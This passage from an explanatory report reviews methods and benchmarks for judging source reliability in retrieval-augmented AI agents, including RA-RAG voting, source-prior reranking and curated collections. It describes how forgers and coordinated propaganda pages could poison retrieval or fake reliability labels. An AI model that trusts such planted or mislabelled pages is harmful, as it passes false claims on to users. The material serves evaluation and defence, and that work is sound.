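Suppose the programs extract three facts from a site, and the facts have a 95%, 90% and 40% chance of being true. A plain average gives the site an accuracy of 75%. If the site certainly states the first two facts but there is only a 10% chance that it states the third, weighting each fact by the chance that the site states it gives an accuracy of (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.04)/2.1, or 90%.

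In a random sample of 2,000 sites, these scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. The team also hand-checked a sample of ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

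This seems to conflict with Griffiths and Christensen's correlation of 0.59 between PageRank and quality on depression sites. But their quality measure gave higher scores to sites that covered more of a treatment guideline, while Knowledge-Based Trust ignores how much a site covers.

The method could score only about a fifth of the 26 million sites in the data, because it needs at least five extracted facts per site. Many small sites don't state that many facts in a form the programs could read. Current language models could probably extract more, but you still couldn't use a database of birthplaces and film titles to check whether a supplement works.

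Trivial facts are another weakness. Of the 100 sites checked by hand, 12 had too few non-trivial facts. On a Hindi film site, for instance, most of the extracted facts might be that a film is in Hindi. A forger can exploit this by copying 1,000 correct facts from an encyclopedia and adding ten false claims about a supplement. The site's overall accuracy would be 99%, even though all its claims about the supplement were false. Scoring each topic separately would expose this site, but each score would rest on fewer facts, and more small sites would have too few to score.

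### Votes weighted by reliability

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability without a database of known facts. Their method, RA-RAG, has a model answer the same question several times, each time using documents from only one source. It discards answers that the documents don't support, groups the rest by meaning, and takes a weighted vote.

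The weights come from a set of test questions. At first every source has an equal vote. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, and with *N* sources its weight is

weight = N × reliability − 1

The method then repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing. A source that agrees with the winner only one time in *N* has a weight of zero.

Suppose three sources each answer ten test questions, and the winning answer matches A's nine times, B's eight times and C's four times.

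| Source | Reliability | Weight | Weight after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 | −0.1 |

If B and C now agree against A, they have 1.6 votes to A's 1.7, so A wins a question it would have lost under simple majority voting. In the second round, A also wins the one test question it had lost, which raises its reliability to 1.0 and lowers the others'. From then on, A always wins. This is useful if A is the best source, but the method measures only agreement, and with so few sources, one that starts slightly ahead can become the standard for judging the rest.

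Hwang and colleagues tested the method with nine simulated sources. Reliable sources gave correct information 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10%. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answered correctly.

| Adversaries among nine sources | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
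| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities. This held even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries, because they didn't coordinate. Each adversary picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so two honest sources that agreed could often outvote them. If five of the nine sources had always given the same false answer, they would usually have won the first vote and received the highest weights, and the honest sources would have looked unreliable. Propaganda networks repeat the same claims, so an operator would have to detect copies before using a method like this.

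The method also gave reasonable estimates for three real sources. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, compared with 0.165 based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Its estimate for an X account that posted breaking news was 0.660, and the true figure was 0.738. It checked the claims against Google News, which may have included coverage of PolitiFact's verdicts and made the politicians easier to score.

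Asking the model to answer from every source would be slow, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source, works down the list, and stops once it has answers from four sources. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The reliability formula does not account for sample size, so a new site with correct answers to two out of two test questions outranks an established site with 190 out of 200. Requiring a minimum number of answers would fix this but exclude new sites. A forger can also earn a good score with accurate pages and start lying later, or take over an account that already has a good score. In either case, the agent would keep trusting the source until the operator reran the test questions.

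### Weights for types of source

A simpler approach gives each type of source a fixed weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a document's similarity to the query by such a source prior:

score = similarity × weight

The weights were 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Multiplying similarity by weight would give a journal article with a similarity of 0.60 a score of 0.57, ahead of an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.85 and a score of about 0.26.

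The researchers tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. Over ten queries, the average share of the top five results that were relevant (Precision@5) rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so the gain doesn't directly measure accuracy. The misleading documents took 16 of the 50 top-five places without the weights and 14 with them. Their share fell for four queries and rose for two.

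Even this small reduction depended on correct labels. The researchers had labelled each misleading document as AI-generated or user-generated, so the system never had to work out what it was. That is hard to do on the web, where a spammer can call a page a peer-reviewed study. Such a label would raise the score of the post in the example from 0.26 to 0.81. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the weights could bypass them this way. An agent that tried to detect the deception from the page's address, layout or references would again be relying on surface signals.

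The address filter that Yao and colleagues tested also relied on prior assumptions about which sources are reliable, but it identified sources by their real web addresses, which are harder to fake than a label.

Fixed weights take almost no time to apply, but they treat all sources of the same type alike. To rank equally with a journal article, a specialist's blog needs a similarity score nearly twice as high, and an unknown site needs one 2.7 times as high. The rewritten CDC page on vaccines and autism would get the full weight given to government sources.

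### Curated collections

With a curated collection, people choose the sources before anyone asks a question. Evrópuvefur, a government-funded service run by the University of Iceland, answers questions about the European Union. Its developers tried a curated collection and open web search before Iceland's August 29, 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports five experts' 551 evaluations of 449 AI-generated answers.

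The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged curated sources far less often, and only for being out of date. However, the model answered more questions with web search. When the curated collection was insufficient, the model declined to answer.

The 35% figure is the share of answers with at least one bad source, so the share of sources that were bad was probably much lower. For example, if each answer cited five sources and 8% of all sources were bad, about 34% of answers would contain at least one. An answer that cites a flagged source can also still be correct.

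Web search also missed good sources. None of its 287 answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Listing trusted domains in the system prompt raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. A filter in the search tool would enforce the list, but it would leave more questions unanswered.

To get a false page into a curated collection, an attacker has to deceive a curator, break into the system, or alter an approved page. Storing copies of approved pages prevents the third attack, but the copies go out of date. Somebody also has to maintain the collection, and a new source stays out until a curator reviews it. Like an allow list, a curated collection therefore works best for a narrow subject such as the EU.

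### Reliability labels in chatbots

Third-party labels inform the reader but don't change which sources the agent chooses. NewsGuard's browser extension, for example, has labelled news sources in chatbot answers since May 2026. As Novaknown points out, the chatbots don't use these ratings. A label therefore can't remove a false claim from an answer, and it helps only readers who have paid for the extension and notice the rating.

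NewsGuard's audit of election answers didn't test whether labels change what readers believe. The closest evidence comes from another part of Schlichtkrull's study, in which the same eleven researchers answered questions using two conflicting sources. They rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 1.95 out of 5 with a background check and 2.88 without one. But these researchers work on fact-checking and related problems, and the checks were part of the task. Ordinary users may overlook a small label, as most Chrome users seem to have overlooked the company name beside a web address.

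A forger who wants a good rating has to satisfy the raters or buy a site that already has one. The disclosures that NewsGuard rewards are easier to supply than accurate reporting. Raters also need time to review each site, so a new local newspaper and a new imitation of one would both start out unrated.

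## How can an agent's judgement of sources be tested?

To find out whether an agent judges a source's reliability or only its proxy signals, a tester needs accurate pages that look unreliable and inaccurate pages that look reliable. Most current evaluations don't set out to include either. They score the reputation of the sites an agent cites, which is circular because the agent may have used the same signal to choose those sites. Yao and colleagues, for example, used PageRank as the ground truth for authority. An agent can do well on such a test by citing famous sites, even for false claims.

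### Scoring the reputation of cited sites

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates deep research agents. For one of its measures, a language model scores the reputation of each cited domain from 1 to 10, without considering what the page says. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, and social media sites get 3 or less. A separate measure, factuality, checks up to 30 of a report's claims against new web searches, regardless of which sources the report cited. The table shows both measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

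| Agent | Domain reputation | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 85.1 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 18.0 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 3.4 | 55.1 |

The agent with the best domain score had the lowest factuality, so a domain score can't be used as a measure of accuracy. This doesn't show that reputable sites mislead agents, because the other two agents rarely cited anything, which probably explains their low domain scores.

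Checking that each cited page supports its claim also misses false claims that a web page supports. Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a web page that supported it. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with the false ones. A citation check from another benchmark stayed near 100% throughout, while DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the rise in false claims. One false claim, that cracking your knuckles raises the risk of arthritis, was supported by a page at a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) address. The claim would pass the citation check, and the page would probably get a top reputation score.

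DREAM's factuality measure is much less circular, but it depends on what the judge finds on the web. If propagandists dominate a topic, the judge may find the same false pages as the agent. The measure also leaves out claims that the judge can't verify, so a report with 12 supported claims, 3 contradicted ones and 15 unverifiable ones would score 80%.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 sources from 12 AI models and search tools that answered the same 100 queries. A judge model rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, author, ownership, domain authority and layout. The first three count one and a half times as much as the others. GPT-5's sources averaged 89.1 out of 100, and the other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4. The search tool Gensee came third, and one of the researchers works for the company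 that makes it.

Reputation also affects SourceBench's accuracy measure. It gives the top mark to claims backed by government, university or scientific sources, and 3 to a plausible claim without evidence, even if the claim is true. The judge is given the page's address as well as its text, so a famous name could influence the score. Government and university addresses automatically get 5 for domain authority.

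Citing a false page lowers an agent's score only slightly. A page with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks on the other seven measures would score 87 out of 100, higher than 11 of the 12 systems averaged. The page also loses accuracy marks only if the judge recognises that it is false. On 45 pages that two graduate students had graded, the judge's accuracy marks differed from theirs by only 0.37 on average, but the examples in its prompt came from the same 45 pages.

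In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check and counted government sites as credible. They also checked whether the cited pages supported the assistants' statements.

| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to low-credibility sites | Statements supported by cited pages |
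|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% |

None of these measures records whether the assistant rejected the false claim, even though the fact-checkers had already supplied the right answer. An assistant that cited the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism and reported it faithfully would score well on all three.

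Vykopal and colleagues also excluded unrated sites, so an answer that cited one government page and nine unrated sites would score 100% for credibility. Qwen Chat had the largest share of unrated sources. It rarely cited low-credibility sites, but in answers that included at least one, such sites supported about 60% of the factual statements.

The choice of reputation list can change the result as well. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the sources in Google's AI summaries with its first page of ordinary results. The summaries' sources were more credible according to the main measure and two other sets of ratings, but not according to a score based on how sites link to one another. Part of this disagreement arises because the ratings cover different sites. On the main measure, the summaries were ahead by 0.133 among sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, but by only 0.005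 among sites that had a link-based score.

### Citations that check out and still mislead

A real page that supports the answer can still be the wrong kind of source for the question. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to judge 761,495 citations.

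It found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their source, mostly by attributing a claim to it that it didn't contain. On another measure, 27.1% were unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Of all citations, 19.8% failed only on suitability, so checking only whether the page supported the sentence would have missed them.

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations came from unsuitable sources, but 42.3% distorted the source. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Part of this contrast may come from how the cited text was collected. OpenAI's models mark citations inside the text, so the researchers took two sentences around each marker, and one of those sentences may have had nothing to do with the source. Anthropic's software returns the cited passage directly.

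The suitability measure is circular too, because it depends only on the type of source and the subject. A wiki or forum gets 5 out of 5 for programming and 1 for medicine, regardless of the page's content. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test whether the cited claim is true. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic's models cited the NIH while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

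An evaluator might instead count how many cited pages were written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search products. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detection program flagged about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Some of the flagged pages were on official websites, including earth.gov and the NIH's archive of research papers.

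The true share of AI-generated pages may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages were AI-generated. The detector wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but these all dated from before 2022, so they don't show whether it would flag a recent article that a person wrote and a model tidied up.

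Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate, and they note that AI-generated text isn't necessarily poor. A test that penalised an agent for citing flagged pages would replace one proxy signal with another.

### Crossing the text with the label

A better test varies the text and the label separately. The tester writes accurate and inaccurate versions of the same passage, similar in length and style, and shows each version under a strong label, such as a teaching hospital, and a weak one, such as an unknown blog. The result is the share of passages the agent accepts, meaning that it repeats their claim as true. Suppose an agent has these acceptance rates:

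| | Strong label | Weak label |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate text | 95% | 60% |
| Inaccurate text | 70% | 15% |

The label effect is the average gain from a strong label, and the content effect is the average gain from accurate text:

label effect = [(95 − 60) + (70 − 15)] / 2 = 45 points

content effect = [(95 − 70) + (60 − 15)] / 2 = 35 points

This agent relies more on the label than on the text. It accepts a false claim from the hospital more often than a true one from the blog. A strong label also raises its acceptance of inaccurate text by 55 points, compared with 35 points for accurate text.

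An ordinary test could easily hide this. If 80% of accurate pages and 20% of inaccurate ones had strong labels, the agent would accept 88% of the accurate pages and 26% of the inaccurate ones. If forgers then put strong labels on 80% of the inaccurate pages, the agent's acceptance rate for inaccurate pages would rise to 59%, even though the agent hadn't changed.

The label effect doesn't have to be zero, since the publisher's record is legitimate evidence when an agent can't check a claim. The tester should therefore report results separately for claims the agent could have checked, for example by adding up the numbers in a table. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers a way to write such claims. Its plausible and impossible versions describe the same methods and sample sizes, but the figures in the impossible versions couldn't have come from the study described.

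The test also needs many passages. With 100 in each cell of the table, the 10-point difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The test would need about 350 per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Label swaps keep the text fixed, so they measure the effect of the label but not of the content. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) varied the strength of the source, from "one source suggests" to "the verified source", but always attached it to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every source would score perfectly.

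*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It used 220,564 prompts covering every combination of true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. Adding either kind of citation made all seven models hallucinate more. On general knowledge, the hallucination rate was highest, at 35% to 77%, when a true claim had a fabricated citation. The experiment put the citations in the prompt, so it doesn't show how an agent treats pages it finds itself.

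### Choosing the pages

To test an agent's judgement of sources, someone has to decide which texts are accurate without knowing who published them, as the reviewers in the herbal medicine study did. A tester can also choose facts that anyone can check without trusting a publisher, such as a total recalculated from public data.

Swapped labels can produce combinations that an agent would rightly find odd, so the test should also include real pages. Some should be reliable but obscure, such as a specialist's blog or a small-town newspaper. Others should look reputable but be compromised, such as a hijacked university subdomain or an old magazine's domain that has a new owner. A random sample of search results may contain very few of either, so the tester has to look for them.

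The test should also include borderline sources. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an artificial internet in which researchers set each site's credibility in advance. They left out sites of medium credibility because models struggled to tell them apart from the others. Leaving them out makes the results clearer, but a real agent would have to deal with such sites.

A tester can check how an agent handles agreement between sources by surrounding one accurate page with several copies of a false one. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* includes instructions for grading the result, in which the grader groups the cited sources by "evidence root", the original source of their support for the claim.

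### Searching and reporting by topic

Attack success rates in benchmarks differed greatly between inserted pages and pages the agent had to find itself, so a tester should use both. A tester can also record the agent's queries, the results they returned and the sources it cited, as *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) did, to see which step went wrong. Live search results change, so the tester should run all the agents at about the same time and save copies of the pages.

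An average over all topics can hide a dangerous weakness in one of them, so an operator building a medical agent needs the results for medical questions. Seo and colleagues found that 38.3% of citations were unsuitable on high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, compared with 21.1% on other subjects. Vykopal and colleagues found that GPT-4o cited low-credibility sites 1.3% of the time on health but 4.6% on the war in Ukraine.

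### Giving credit for declining to answer

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to support any answer, and a good agent says so. A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. Suppose that agent A answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while agent B answers 60, gets 55 right and declines the other 40. A scores higher, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and B gave five.

The tester can subtract a penalty *c* for each wrong answer:

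score = right answers − *c* × wrong answers

With a penalty of 3, A scores 70 − 90 = −20 and B scores 55 − 15 = 40. Under this rule, an agent gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty, or 75% here. The penalty should reflect the harm a wrong answer would do, so it should be higher for drug doses than for film trivia.

The grader has to compare each answer with the known truth. One of the judges in the attack benchmark by Chen and colleagues rated only how credible an answer appeared, so a confident false answer could score well.

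An agent that declined every question would score zero and still beat A. The test therefore needs many questions that a careful agent can answer, and the tester should report how often the agent declined them. For some of these questions, the only good source should be obscure, so that an agent that rejects every unfamiliar name doesn't look cautious.
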